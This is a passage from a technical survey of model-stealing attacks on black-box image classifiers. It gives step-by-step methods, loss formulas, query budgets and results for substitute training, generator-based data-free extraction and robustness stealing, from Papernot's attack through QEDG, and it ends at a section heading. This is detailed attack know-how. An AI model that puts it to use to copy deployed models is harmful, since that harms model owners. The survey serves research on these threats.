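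$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \hat f_y(x)\big),$$
where $\hat f_y$ is the substitute's score for class $y$. The usual value of $\lambda$ was 0.1, for pixels between 0 and 1.
4. The attacker queries the target for the label of each $x'$, adds the new pairs to the training set, retrains the substitute and returns to step 2.

The training set doubles in every round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To limit this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for three rounds, then altered only 400 randomly drawn images in each later round. With this change, ten rounds took 3,600 queries.

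The plus sign in the formula raises the substitute's score for the label the image already has, which usually moves the image deeper into its class rather than toward the boundary. A refinement reverses the sign every few rounds, and the reversed steps point toward the boundary. On a network that classified handwritten digits, the substitute agreed with the target on 78.01% of test images after nine rounds with the basic version and 89.28% with the alternating sign. Limiting the queries as well reduced agreement to 82.90%. The paper suggests that the alternating sign helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range, so the attacker has to clip them. The gain could also come from queries near the boundary being more useful, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

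Papernot and colleagues wanted adversarial examples and cared little about the substitute's accuracy. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy fooled the target about as often as those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy, or more often. With fairly strong alterations to the images, between 64% and 69% of the examples from each substitute fooled the target.

### Why the two models tend to disagree on altered images

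Many later attacks query the target with adversarial examples made on the substitute. To see why these can be good queries, suppose images differed only in brightness, from 0 to 1. The target labels everything above 0.50 "day" and the rest "night", while the substitute has its boundary at 0.58. The models disagree only between 0.50 and 0.58, and a query at a random brightness has an 8% chance of landing there.

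Now the attacker takes a picture with a brightness of 0.80, which both models label "day", and darkens it until the substitute changes its answer, just below 0.58. The target still labels it "day", so retraining on this label moves the substitute's boundary toward the target's. Once the gap between the boundaries has shrunk to 0.01, only one random query in a hundred will land in it, but a picture darkened this way still does. The method works only if the attacker starts with a day picture, because both models label a night picture "day" once it is brightened past 0.58.

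Disagreement is even more likely with real images, because the attacker alters thousands of pixels in whichever direction changes the substitute's answer fastest, and the target's boundary usually lies farther away in that direction. If the two models agreed on the original image and the alteration fools only the substitute, they disagree on the altered image. The attacker can therefore use an adversarial example that fails to transfer as a query, and correct the substitute with the label the target returns.

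It is less clear how much such a query corrects the substitute. Yu and colleagues justify their attack with the linear case, where $d$ points on the boundary determine a hyperplane. That argument assumes the attacker knows the points lie on the target's boundary. In a halving search, the attacker knows this because two nearby points have different labels. But an adversarial example lies near the substitute's boundary, and its label shows only which side of the target's boundary it is on.

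### Larger alterations and richer answers

CloudLeak combined adversarial queries with pretrained substitutes. The attacker starts with a public pretrained network as the substitute, alters images related to the target's task so that the current substitute misclassifies them, and retrains its last few layers on the target's answers to those images. Yu and colleagues compared four ways of altering the images, including their own, FeatureFool. It changes a source image as little as possible to make its features in the substitute closer, by a set margin, to those of a guide image from another class than to its original features.

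The table shows how many points more accurate the copy was when trained with FeatureFool queries than with the same number of unaltered, randomly chosen images. The targets were models on commercial platforms, each tested at three query budgets.

| Task | Query budgets | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 430, 1,290, 2,150 | +5.75 | +21.61 | +6.02 |
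| Flowers | 510, 1,530, 2,550 | +5.59 | +8.33 | +8.92 |
| Offensive images | 500, 1,000, 1,500 | +11.10 | +14.80 | +15.50 |
| Facial expressions | 680, 1,360, 2,000 | +17.90 | +22.19 | +12.66 |

These gains are much larger than those from carefully choosing unaltered images. Yu and colleagues conclude that the advantage shrinks as the number of queries grows, but their figures support this for only two of the four tasks. For the other two, flowers and offensive images, the gain in points grew with each increase in the query budget.

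A label-only attacker probably wouldn't gain as much. Yu and colleagues describe an attacker who sees "labels or confidence scores" and don't specify which they used. But the services they attacked returned scores, and Oliynyk and colleagues list CloudLeak as an attack that uses probabilities. Having scores instead of labels matters most near the boundary, because an attacker can tell from a score of 0.52 that the target's boundary is close, but can't tell this from a label.

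*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) was designed for targets that return only labels, and it makes a much larger change to the image. It erases a region chosen using a class activation map, which is a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a network's output. Suppose a photograph shows a truck with a dog beside it, and the target labels it "truck". With the truck erased, the target may label it "dog". The second label recovers some of what a probability vector would have shown, in this case that "dog" was the runner-up. The attack also erases random regions and trains the substitute on its own soft labels for these images, to keep it from overfitting to the hard labels. This step needs no further queries to the target.

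In Oliynyk and colleagues' comparison of published attacks, *Black-Box Dissector* reached 82.14% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries and proxy data. ActiveThief and Army of Thieves only select images, and at the same budget one scored lower and the other higher. Even allowing for the different targets and substitutes, erasing has no clear lead over good selection.

An attacker who sees probabilities can also estimate the target's gradient by altering one superpixel (a patch of similar neighboring pixels) at a time and recording how much the scores change. This fails for most images when the attacker sees only labels, because a small change to one patch doesn't change the top class. The attacker would first have to move each image to the boundary by binary search, which takes more queries.

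### What altered images add when the answers are labels

The 2025 experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues tests the label-only case more directly. In each round, the attacker drew random images from the pool of synthetic pictures, used DeepFool to make an adversarial version of each on the current substitute, and queried the target with both versions, so up to half the budget went to altered images.

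This changed the fidelity of a ResNet-18 substitute by −3.79 to +2.98 points compared with spending the whole budget on random unaltered pictures. Fidelity fell in 9 of the 15 combinations of target and budget. It fell at every budget for the SimpleNet target, but rose at every budget except the smallest for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch. As with active sampling, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

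The researchers also tested a combined strategy, in which the attacker chose images with active sampling and then added altered versions of them. The table gives the average change in fidelity, in points, across the three targets for each of the three strategies.

| Queries | Random images plus altered versions | Chosen images, unaltered | Chosen images plus altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.88 | +0.41 | −2.11 |
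| 5,000 | −1.77 | +0.28 | −0.28 |
| 10,000 | −0.38 | +4.47 | +2.47 |
| 20,000 | +0.70 | +2.76 | +1.82 |
| 45,000 | +0.13 | pool used up | +0.80 |

At every query budget where the comparison is possible, the attacker did better on average by selecting images and querying them unmodified than by also moving some of them across the substitute's boundary. The selection rule already favored images close to that boundary, and moving them across it used queries that would have helped the attacker more on new images.

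One likely reason is that DeepFool's alterations are too small. The new image is almost identical to the old one, so the target will usually give it the same label. Training on that label then corrects the substitute's boundary slightly near one image, in one direction out of 3,072, and a test image is unlikely to fall in the small region affected.

The transferability results fit this explanation. Oliynyk and colleagues used DeepFool to make adversarial examples on their finished substitutes, and only 0% to 16% of these fooled the target. At least 84% of the altered images therefore left the target's answer unchanged. They also suspect the alterations were too small. The attacks by Pal and colleagues and by Papernot and colleagues reached rates of 60% to 85% on several targets, but with much stronger alterations, so the low rates here don't show that the substitutes were poor copies. If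 most alterations also left the target's answer unchanged during the attack, most altered queries exposed a disagreement between the models, as intended, and still did little for fidelity.

Fidelity scores may also miss some of the benefit, because researchers measure fidelity on natural images, most of which are probably not near a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues inferred this about the test data for their multiclass regressions, because the copies made fewer errors on it than on random inputs. The Fashion-MNIST copies by Jagielski and colleagues also matched their target far less often on adversarial examples than on test images, so two models can have quite different boundaries and still agree on nearly all ordinary images. Better boundaries would then improve transferability more than fidelity. Papernot and colleagues found some support for this when training for more rounds raised transferability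 by 3 to 9 points for small and moderate alterations, though it fell slightly for the strongest ones. But more rounds also meant more training data, so the boundary queries may not have caused the gains.

This can't fully explain the 2025 results, though. The substitutes trained on synthetic pictures disagreed with their targets on roughly a quarter of real test images, and slightly misplaced boundaries are unlikely to cause that much disagreement. More probably, the substitutes' training data included nothing like many of the real photographs, and small changes to synthetic pictures don't make up for that. Oliynyk and colleagues report the effect of altered images separately only for synthetic pictures, so the effect could differ for an attacker with real ones.

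Altered images are more useful to an attacker who has few images. Papernot and colleagues started some attacks with only 100 images of digits, and their substitutes learned nothing from random noise, so altering the digits was a practical way to get more labels. The 2025 results suggest that altered copies can also replace new pictures at large budgets. With 45,000 queries, an attack that used altered copies for up to half of them had about the same average fidelity as one that used 45,000 different pictures. An attacker with no images can train a generator to produce inputs near the boundary, but an attacker with plenty of unlabeled photographs will usually learn more by sending those.

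## How can a classifier be copied with no real data when it returns only labels?

An attacker with no images can send random noise, but this works only on easy tasks. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, sent noise to a classifier of house numbers and got a copy with 77.68% accuracy. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, the same method's copy reached 10.00%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even though both targets returned full probabilities. Attacks on harder tasks therefore train a generator to produce more useful queries, and the first such attacks needed the target's probabilities to train it.

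### Training a generator on disagreement

MAZE and DFME, an attack that Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) introduced at about the same time in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, work in the same way. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The attacker sends this image to the target and compares the target's probability vector $p$ with the substitute's, $\hat p$. The substitute's training reduces the difference between the two, and the generator's training increases it:

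$$\min_{\hat p}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_z\Big[L\big(p(G(z)),\,\hat p(G(z))\big)\Big],$$

where $L$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The generator thus keeps producing images on which the substitute is still wrong.

To train the generator, the attacker has to know how $L$ changes when each pixel changes. The substitute's part in this is easy to compute because the attacker has its weights. For the target's part, both attacks use an estimate called forward differences. The attacker shifts the image $x$ by a tiny step $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries the target again and records the change:

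$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i .$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), $m$ is the number of directions tried, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001 in both attacks.

These extra queries leave fewer for training the substitute. MAZE tries ten directions, so of every 16 queries, 11 go to the generator and only 5 train the substitute. DFME tries one direction, and 5 of every 7 queries train the substitute. On CIFAR-10, MAZE used 30 million queries to train a substitute with 89.85% accuracy, against the target's 92.26%. DFME used 20 million queries and reached 88.1%, against its target's 95.5%. Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce MAZE on their own target, but reached at most 45.6%.

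### Why labels break the estimate

Suppose a target with two classes gives an image a 0.7000 probability of "cat" and the substitute gives it 0.6000, a disagreement of 0.1000. When the attacker brightens the image by 0.001, the target's probability rises to 0.7004 and the substitute's to 0.6001, so the disagreement grows to 0.1003. Dividing the increase of 0.0003 by 0.001 gives a slope of +0.3, so the generator should make brighter images.

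If the target returns only labels, it returns "cat" both before and after the step, and the attacker has to treat each answer as a probability of 1. The disagreement falls from 0.4000 to 0.3999, giving an estimated slope of −0.1, which has the wrong sign. The target's contribution has fallen from +0.4 to zero, and the remaining −0.1 comes entirely from the substitute, so the attacker could have computed it without any queries. If the target's probability kept changing at the same rate, the attacker would have to darken the image by 500 steps of this size before the label changed. The substitute's probability would then be about 0.55. The step that crossed the boundary would switch the target's answer from 1 to 0, so the disagreement would jump from 0.45 to 0.55 and the estimated slope would have a magnitude of about 100.

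When Truong and colleagues randomly reversed the sign of half of their gradient estimates, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the target still returned probabilities. An attacker who sees only labels also cannot use the measure of disagreement preferred in DFME, which compares logits. The attacker can recover logits from probabilities by taking logarithms, but a label amounts to probabilities of 1 and 0, and the logarithm of 0 is not finite.

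In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023) ran DFME with labels alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.35% with the standard training loss and 68.40% with a better-suited one. On CIFAR-100 it reached 6.91%. The attack probably still partly worked on CIFAR-10 because the substitute's share of the gradient is useful by itself. It pushes an image toward the substitute's boundary while the target's label stays the same, much as the adversarial queries in the previous section do.

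### Measuring the distance to the boundary

A small step does change the label at the decision boundary itself. Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, used this in an attack called ZSDB3KD. The idea is that distance can stand in for probability: if an image labeled "cat" lies close to the target's boundary with "dog", the target probably gives "dog" a fairly high probability. The attack has five steps:

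1. The attacker takes two noise images with different labels and finds a boundary point between them by halving.
2. At that point, the attacker tries 200 tiny random changes and records on which side of the boundary each one lands. Averaging these directions, with a plus sign for one side and a minus sign for the other, gives the direction in which the boundary faces.
3. Using this direction, the attacker moves along the boundary to the point nearest the original noise image.
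4. The attacker pushes the image away from that point and repeats the search, up to 100 times for CIFAR-10. Training images usually lie farther from the boundary than noise does, so the pushed images should come to resemble them.
5. For each finished image, the attacker measures the distance $r_j$ to every other class $j$ and turns the distances into a soft label.

For the last step, let $R$ be the sum of $1/r_j$ over the other classes. The image's own class gets a score of $1/R$, and each other class gets $(1/r_j)/R^2$. The attacker then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A cat picture at a distance of 2 from "dog" and 8 from "truck" gets scores of 1.6 for cat, 1.28 for dog and 0.32 for truck, which become probabilities of about 50%, 36% and 14%.

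The copy reached 59.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 79.30%. The images were the weak part, rather than the reconstructed probabilities. When Wang used real CIFAR-10 training images with soft labels reconstructed from distances, the same substitute reached 78.30%, slightly more than the 77.81% it reached with the target's actual probabilities.

ZSDB3KD also needs an extremely large number of queries. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, put the total at 4 billion, or 50,000 for each of the attack's 80,000 images. Wang gives no total, but allows up to 5,000 queries for a boundary search. If all 100 searches for every image used that many, the attack would take 40 billion queries.

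### DFMS-HL: using the substitute's gradient

Sanyal and colleagues' attack, DFMS-HL, needs only about 8 million queries because it doesn't estimate the target's gradient. The attacker trains the generator through the substitute, whose gradients can be computed exactly without querying the target, and uses the target's labels only to train the substitute.

The early substitute is a poor guide, so the attacker also needs some starting images to keep the generator's output from degenerating. These can be real photographs unrelated to the target's task. They can also be drawings that a short program makes by scattering triangles, rectangles and ellipses over a plain background. With drawings, the attack is data-free in the strict sense. With photographs, it is data-free only in the looser sense. The attack then runs as follows:

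1. The attacker trains a generator to imitate the starting images. This takes no queries.
2. The target labels 50,000 images, a mix of starting images and generated ones, and the attacker trains a first substitute on them.
3. The attacker improves the generator using this substitute, again without queries.
4. The target labels 50,000 images from the improved generator, and the attacker trains a new substitute from scratch.
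5. The attacker alternates between one training step for the generator and one for the substitute, with new labels from the target for each batch, until the budget runs out.

The generator's training combines two losses. The first, the adversarial loss, keeps its images similar to the starting images (it has nothing to do with adversarial examples). A third network, the discriminator $D$, estimates the probability that an image comes from the starting set and not from the generator. The two networks train against each other:

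$$\min_G\;\max_D\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a starting image. In a test on a smaller network, the copy's accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06% when Sanyal and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, and the generated images became degenerate.

The second loss keeps the classes balanced. For a batch of $N$ generated images and $K$ classes, the attacker averages the substitute's probabilities for each class and computes

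$$L_{\text{div}}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\alpha_j\log\alpha_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_j(x_i).$$

This is the negative entropy of the average. With two classes, a batch of images all confidently classified as cats has a loss of 0, and a batch that is half cats and half dogs has a loss of −0.69, the minimum. Training lowers the loss, which pushes the generator toward an even mix. The formula uses only the average, so a batch of images that each look half cat and half dog also has a loss of −0.69.

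Generators need this push because of mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Without the class-diversity loss, Sanyal and colleagues' generator produced very few images in three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This would do less harm if the target returned probabilities, because an image labeled "truck" would also come with a probability for "frog", so every query would carry some information about every class. With labels alone, the substitute gets a positive example of a frog only when the target labels an image "frog". If the generator never produces such an image, all the substitute learns about frogs is which images are not frogs. The class-diversity loss raised accuracy by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, and its exact weight in the total loss made little difference.

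The cost of the attack is simple to count. Let $E$ be the number of rounds in the alternating stage and $N_P$ the number of starting images, which is also the number of queries per round. Then

$$\text{Queries}=2\times 50{,}000+E\times N_P .$$

With 50,000 drawings and 150 rounds, the total is 7.6 million queries. Every query produces a label for training the substitute, whereas MAZE used most of its queries to train the generator.

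### What the starting images contribute

The table shows how the accuracy of a ResNet-18 copy on CIFAR-10 depended on the starting images. The main target was a ResNet-34 with 95.59% accuracy. The paper describes the target inconsistently for the house numbers, the faces and the two ImageNet subsets, so small differences in those rows mean little.

| Starting images | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|
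| Drawn shapes | 84.51% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.83% |
| 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 85.53% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 85.82% |
| 10 ImageNet classes (Imagenette) | 90.06% |
| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% |
| 200 ImageNet classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 92.26% |

Photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes, such as furniture, flowers and trees, beat drawn shapes by 7.55 points. But photographs of faces, house numbers or only ten kinds of object were barely better than the shapes. So real photographs help mainly when they are varied or include things that resemble the target's classes, as ImageNet's animals and vehicles do.

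The gap was far larger on CIFAR-100. Against a target with 78.52% accuracy, the copy reached 72.83% when the attacker started from CIFAR-10 images and 43.56% when it started from shapes, using about 10 million queries each time. With a hundred classes, the generator has much more difficulty producing images of every class from only triangles and ellipses.

Both photograph results probably overstate how well the attack works. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, but Truong and colleagues point out that both come from the same larger collection of images. The starting photographs therefore resemble the target's training data in size, framing and style. Someone attacking a model trained on private medical scans would have no images that similar to start from, so the results with shapes are a better guide to how DFMS-HL would perform there.

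The generator still makes the copy much more accurate than the attacker's photographs alone do. In Sanyal and colleagues' comparison on a target with 82.5% accuracy, an attacker who sent photographs from the 40 CIFAR-100 classes as queries and received probabilities got a copy with 65.70% accuracy. DFMS-HL started from the same photographs, received only labels and reached 76.02%. With photographs from ten classes, the figures were 46.60% and 71.36%. However, DFMS-HL uses millions of queries, while the first attacker can send only one per photograph.

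Beetham and colleagues ran DFMS-HL with shapes against their own CIFAR-10 target and obtained 79.61%, compared with 84.51% in the original paper. Their target had almost the same accuracy as the original one.

### Disagreement between two substitutes

DFMS-HL gives the generator no reason to look for images on which the substitute is wrong. Beetham and colleagues' attack, Dual Students, brings this back by training two substitutes on the same labels. The generator's training increases the difference between their answers, $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$. By the triangle inequality,

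$$\lVert \hat p_1(x)-\hat p_2(x)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \hat p_1(x)-p(x)\rVert+\lVert \hat p_2(x)-p(x)\rVert ,$$

which is the reasoning behind the committee rule described earlier. If one substitute gives "cat" 0.9 and the other 0.3, at least one of them is off by 0.3 or more, whatever the target's probability is. The attacker has both sets of weights, so every gradient is exact, and the target answers no queries for the generator's benefit.

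The inequality doesn't rule out two substitutes agreeing on an image and both being wrong, in which case nothing draws the generator to that image. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *DisGUIDE* that an attack of this kind could in theory get stuck there, though this did not happen in their experiments. Their attack also uses two substitutes, which start from different random weights, and adds DFMS-HL's class-diversity loss. It borrows experience replay from MAZE, in which the attacker stores up to a million labeled images and retrains the substitutes on old batches, which requires no new queries. Without replay, a substitute tends to forget images from earlier in the attack as the generator moves on to new ones.

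The table compares the label-only versions of the three attacks. Only DFMS-HL uses starting images, here the drawn shapes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: queries | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: queries | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFMS-HL | 8 million | 84.51% | 10 million | 43.56% |
| Dual Students | 20 million | 78.72% | 20 million | 9.77% |
| DisGUIDE | 8 million | 87.93% | 10 million | 62.04% |

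All the CIFAR-10 targets had about 95.5% accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 targets about 78%. DisGUIDE's figures are averages over five runs, with margins of 1.74 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.03 on CIFAR-100. DisGUIDE needed about 4 million queries to match DFMS-HL's final accuracy on either dataset.

Disagreement alone is clearly not enough when there are many classes. Dual Students has no loss for class balance, and Beetham and colleagues found that in every run on CIFAR-100, some classes rarely appeared among the generated images. The same attack reached 45.32% with probabilities, which fits the argument that balance matters more when the target returns only labels. DisGUIDE has both the balance loss and replay, and it reached 58.72% on CIFAR-100 against a ResNet-34, the same architecture Dual Students attacked. The target's architecture therefore explains little of the gap, but the two papers also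 differ in other training settings, so the comparison can't show how much each addition contributed. *CaBaGe* (2024) later went further, using an ensemble of generators designed for class balance.

Disagreement between substitutes is also useful as a final stage of training. Beetham and colleagues paired a finished DFMS-HL copy with a new second substitute and a new generator, then made another million queries. Accuracy rose from 79.61% to 85.06% on CIFAR-10, but by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

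These figures measure accuracy and don't determine fidelity exactly. By the bounds given earlier, DisGUIDE's copy must agree with its target on between 83% and 92% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and on between 40% and 84% for CIFAR-100.

The copies can nevertheless be very good for making adversarial examples. Beetham and colleagues used their DFMS-HL copy to make examples with alterations of at most 3/255 of the pixel range, and 72.40% of these fooled the CIFAR-10 target. Examples made on a network trained on the target's own data fooled it only 55.01% of the time, although such a network would normally be more accurate than the copy. Beetham and colleagues attribute the difference to the millions of queries, which bring the copy's gradients closer to the target's.

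### Copying a target's robustness

Some providers train their models on adversarial examples, which makes the models harder to fool but takes much more computation. An attacker may want to steal this robustness as well. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures it as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them. In this paper, the alterations come from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and change each pixel by at most 8/255.

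Their method, DFHL-RS, trains a generator through the substitute, as DFMS-HL does, but with no starting images and no discriminator. In each round, the attacker draws a class at random for every image in a batch and trains the generator until the substitute assigns the images to those classes. The batch goes into a memory bank. The attacker then draws stored images, alters them to make the substitute as uncertain as possible, and sends only the altered versions to the target. The alteration repeats the step

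$$x \leftarrow x+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x H(x)\big)$$

ten times, where $H$ is the entropy of the substitute's answer and $\alpha$ is 0.03. Yuan and colleagues call the results high-entropy examples.

An earlier method, uncertain examples, aimed for equal probabilities for all classes. In a two-dimensional demonstration by Yuan and colleagues, its queries gathered at the point where all the class regions meet, while high-entropy examples spread out along the boundaries. Equal probabilities also give the highest entropy, so the two methods have the same goal in principle but take different paths over a few steps. The more important change may be that DFHL-RS puts no limit on the total alteration. In a test with real photographs as queries, restoring the limit lowered robust accuracy from 18.98% to 15.90%, while restoring the old goal lowered it only to 18.26%. This fits the suspicion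 in the previous section that the substitute learns little from many altered queries because the alterations are too small.

| | Target, clean | Copy, clean | Target, robust | Copy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.57% | 77.86% | 47.91% | 39.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.76% | 51.94% | 26.84% | 19.30% |

On CIFAR-10, the copy was 4.71 points below its target in clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and 8.40 points below in robust accuracy (on altered ones). Its clean accuracy was lower than DisGUIDE's mostly because the robust target was less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues used ordinary adversarial examples as queries in the same framework, the copy reached only 67.78% clean and 27.89% robust accuracy.

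DFHL-RS used 38.4 million queries on CIFAR-10. Halving that number lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points and robust accuracy by 3 to 5, depending on which part of the training the attacker shortened. Removing the class-diversity loss lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, compared with 6 in DFMS-HL. This is probably because DFHL-RS already chooses classes at random, which keeps them roughly balanced.

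### Not knowing when to stop

All these attacks alternate between updating the generator and training the substitute, so the images the substitute learns from keep changing. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, show that the substitute's accuracy can vary widely as a result. In their run of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the substitute had 51.43% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million.

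A researcher with the test set can keep the best version, but an attacker without real images can't tell which version that is. Checking agreement on synthetic images helps little because, as described earlier, agreement can be much higher on those than on real ones.

Rosenthal and colleagues saw much smaller swings in their own runs. Accuracy averaged 87.93% at the end of a run and 88.94% at the run's best point. They lowered the learning rate at 40% and 80% of the budget, which usually makes late training more stable, so the size of the swings may depend on such settings.

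Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, MetaDFME, keeps a slowly changing base generator with weights $\theta$. In each round, the attacker copies it and trains the copy for a few steps on disagreement and class balance, which gives weights $\hat\theta$. The adapted copy makes that round's queries, and the base generator then moves only part of the way toward it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,(\hat\theta-\theta),$$

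where $\eta$ sets how far. Because every round starts from nearly the same generator, the images shift less between rounds. Nguyen and colleagues developed and tested the attack for targets that return only the top label. They report steadier training and accuracy up to 10.3 points higher than DisGUIDE's under the same conditions, across four image datasets.

Even with steadier training, an attacker still has to choose the settings. Truong and colleagues note that their query budgets leave out tuning, and that the results seem sensitive to it. DisGUIDE's weight for class balance, for example, is five times as large for CIFAR-10 as for CIFAR-100. An attacker with no test images would have to guess such values or carry them over from experiments on other models.

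## How few queries can a data-free attack manage with?

Two kinds of data-free attack need thousands of queries instead of millions. The first still trains a generator from random weights but tries to learn more from each answer. The second uses an image generator that a company has already trained on real pictures, so it is data-free only in the looser sense. On CIFAR-10, the best-documented attack of the first kind reaches about 44% accuracy with 30,000 queries, while attacks of the second kind reach about 80% with 10,000 or fewer.

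### Learning more from each query

*IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) trains the generator through the substitute, as DFMS-HL does, but with no starting images. In each round, the attacker creates a new generator with random weights, assigns a random class to each of 250 images, and trains the generator for only five steps to produce images that the substitute puts in those classes. A second loss keeps the classes balanced. The target then labels each image once, and the substitute trains on those labels. A budget of 250,000 queries allows 1,000 rounds, after which the substitute had 68.82% accuracy, compared with the target's 93.85%.

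Accuracy fell sharply, to 55.32%, when the attacker kept the old generator instead of starting over with a new one each time, probably because a single generator keeps producing similar images. Removing the balance loss lowered accuracy to 62.68%.

*Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a very similar attack, which later papers call DFTA. When training the substitute, it also gives double weight to images on which the target and the substitute disagree, and to images whose adversarial examples both models label the same way. Checking an adversarial example takes another query.

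### QEDG: images near the boundary, spread along it

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, argue that generators like these waste queries. They produce images that the substitute classifies confidently, the target usually agrees, and the label teaches the substitute little. Their attack, QEDG, looks for images on which the two models disagree, and expects to find them near the substitute's decision boundary. The generator's loss has three parts:

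$$L_G = L_{\text{clf}} + \alpha L_{\text{harm}} + \beta L_{\text{div}}.$$

The first part pushes each image toward its assigned class, as in IDEAL. The second, the harmony loss, is the variance of the substitute's class probabilities, averaged over the $N$ images in a batch:

$$L_{\text{harm}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\hat p_k(x_i)-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2 .$$

With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.161. An image on the boundary between two classes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, has a variance of 0.056, and one with a probability of one third for each class has a variance of 0. The harmony loss therefore moves images past the boundaries between two classes to the point where all the classes meet. Yuan and colleagues saw the same problem with uncertain examples.

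The third part, the diversity loss, counteracts this. It is the negative of the average distance between pairs of images in the same class, so it falls as the images become less alike. Pei and colleagues base the distance on cosine similarity, which treats each image as a vector of numbers and compares the vectors' directions. Together, the two losses should spread the images along the boundaries. The weights are $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.7$, which they chose using handwritten digits.

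The attacker stores every image with the target's label and reuses both in later rounds. If the substitute already gives an image the target's label, the attacker flips or rotates the image and trains on the new version with the old label. This needs no new queries, but it relies on the target giving the altered image the same label, which it usually did in tests on digits and CIFAR-10. The attacker doesn't alter images on which the two models disagree, because they probably lie close to the boundary, but gives them five times as much weight in training.

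The table shows the comparison by Pei and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-34 target that returned only labels and a ResNet-18 substitute.

| Attack | Queries | Accuracy | "Consistency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 250,000 | 12.35% | 2.94% |
| DFHL-RS | 1,000,000 | 34.82% | 28.69% |
| IDEAL | 50,000 | 33.88% | 27.47% |
| DFTA | 50,000 | 39.45% | 34.03% |
| QEDG | 30,000 | 43.86% | 39.45% |

The last column is not fidelity. It is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

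$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which the models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The CIFAR-10 test images are spread evenly over ten classes, so an accurate target gives each class about a tenth of the time and $p_e$ is about 0.10. A kappa of 39.45% then corresponds to a fidelity of about 45.5%.

QEDG needs far fewer queries than the other attacks in the table, but its copy is still wrong on more than half of the test images. The copy did better on simpler images, with 80.24% accuracy on handwritten digits after 5,000 queries, and worse on CIFAR-100, with 22.32% after 200,000.

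Up to 78.64% of its adversarial examples fooled the target on CIFAR-10, but this is less impressive than it looks because Pei and colleagues allowed alterations of up to 32/255 of the pixel range. Alterations this large seem to work almost regardless of how good the copy is. With the same limit on CIFAR-100, examples from a DFHL-RS copy with only 15.87% accuracy fooled the target 87% to 88% of the time.

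Pei and colleagues also tested the parts of QEDG separately on CIFAR-10.

| Diversity loss | Harmony loss | Augmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | 23.1% |
| no | yes | yes | 31.2% |
| no | no | yes | 31.9% |
| yes | yes | no | 38.8% |
| yes | no | no | 40.8% |
| yes | no | yes | 41.9% |
| yes | yes | yes | 43.8% |

Most of the gain comes from making the images more varied. The diversity loss added 10 to 16 points of accuracy in every comparison, and augmentation added 1 to 8. The harmony loss, which is meant to find informative images, lowered accuracy in two of three comparisons and raised it by 1.9 points in the third. This agrees with the weak results described earlier for boundary queries on synthetic images. With few queries, the substitute benefits more from varied images than from images near the boundary.

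QEDG's lead over its rivals is uncertain, because results for the same attack vary widely between papers. With 250,000 queries on CIFAR-10, DFME reached 12.35% in the tests by Pei and colleagues and 37.91% in the IDEAL paper's tests. IDEAL reached 63.77% with 200,000 queries in its own paper and 33.88% with 50,000 in the tests by Pei and colleagues. These two results don't contradict each other, since the budgets differ, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the budget.

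### Borrowing a trained generator

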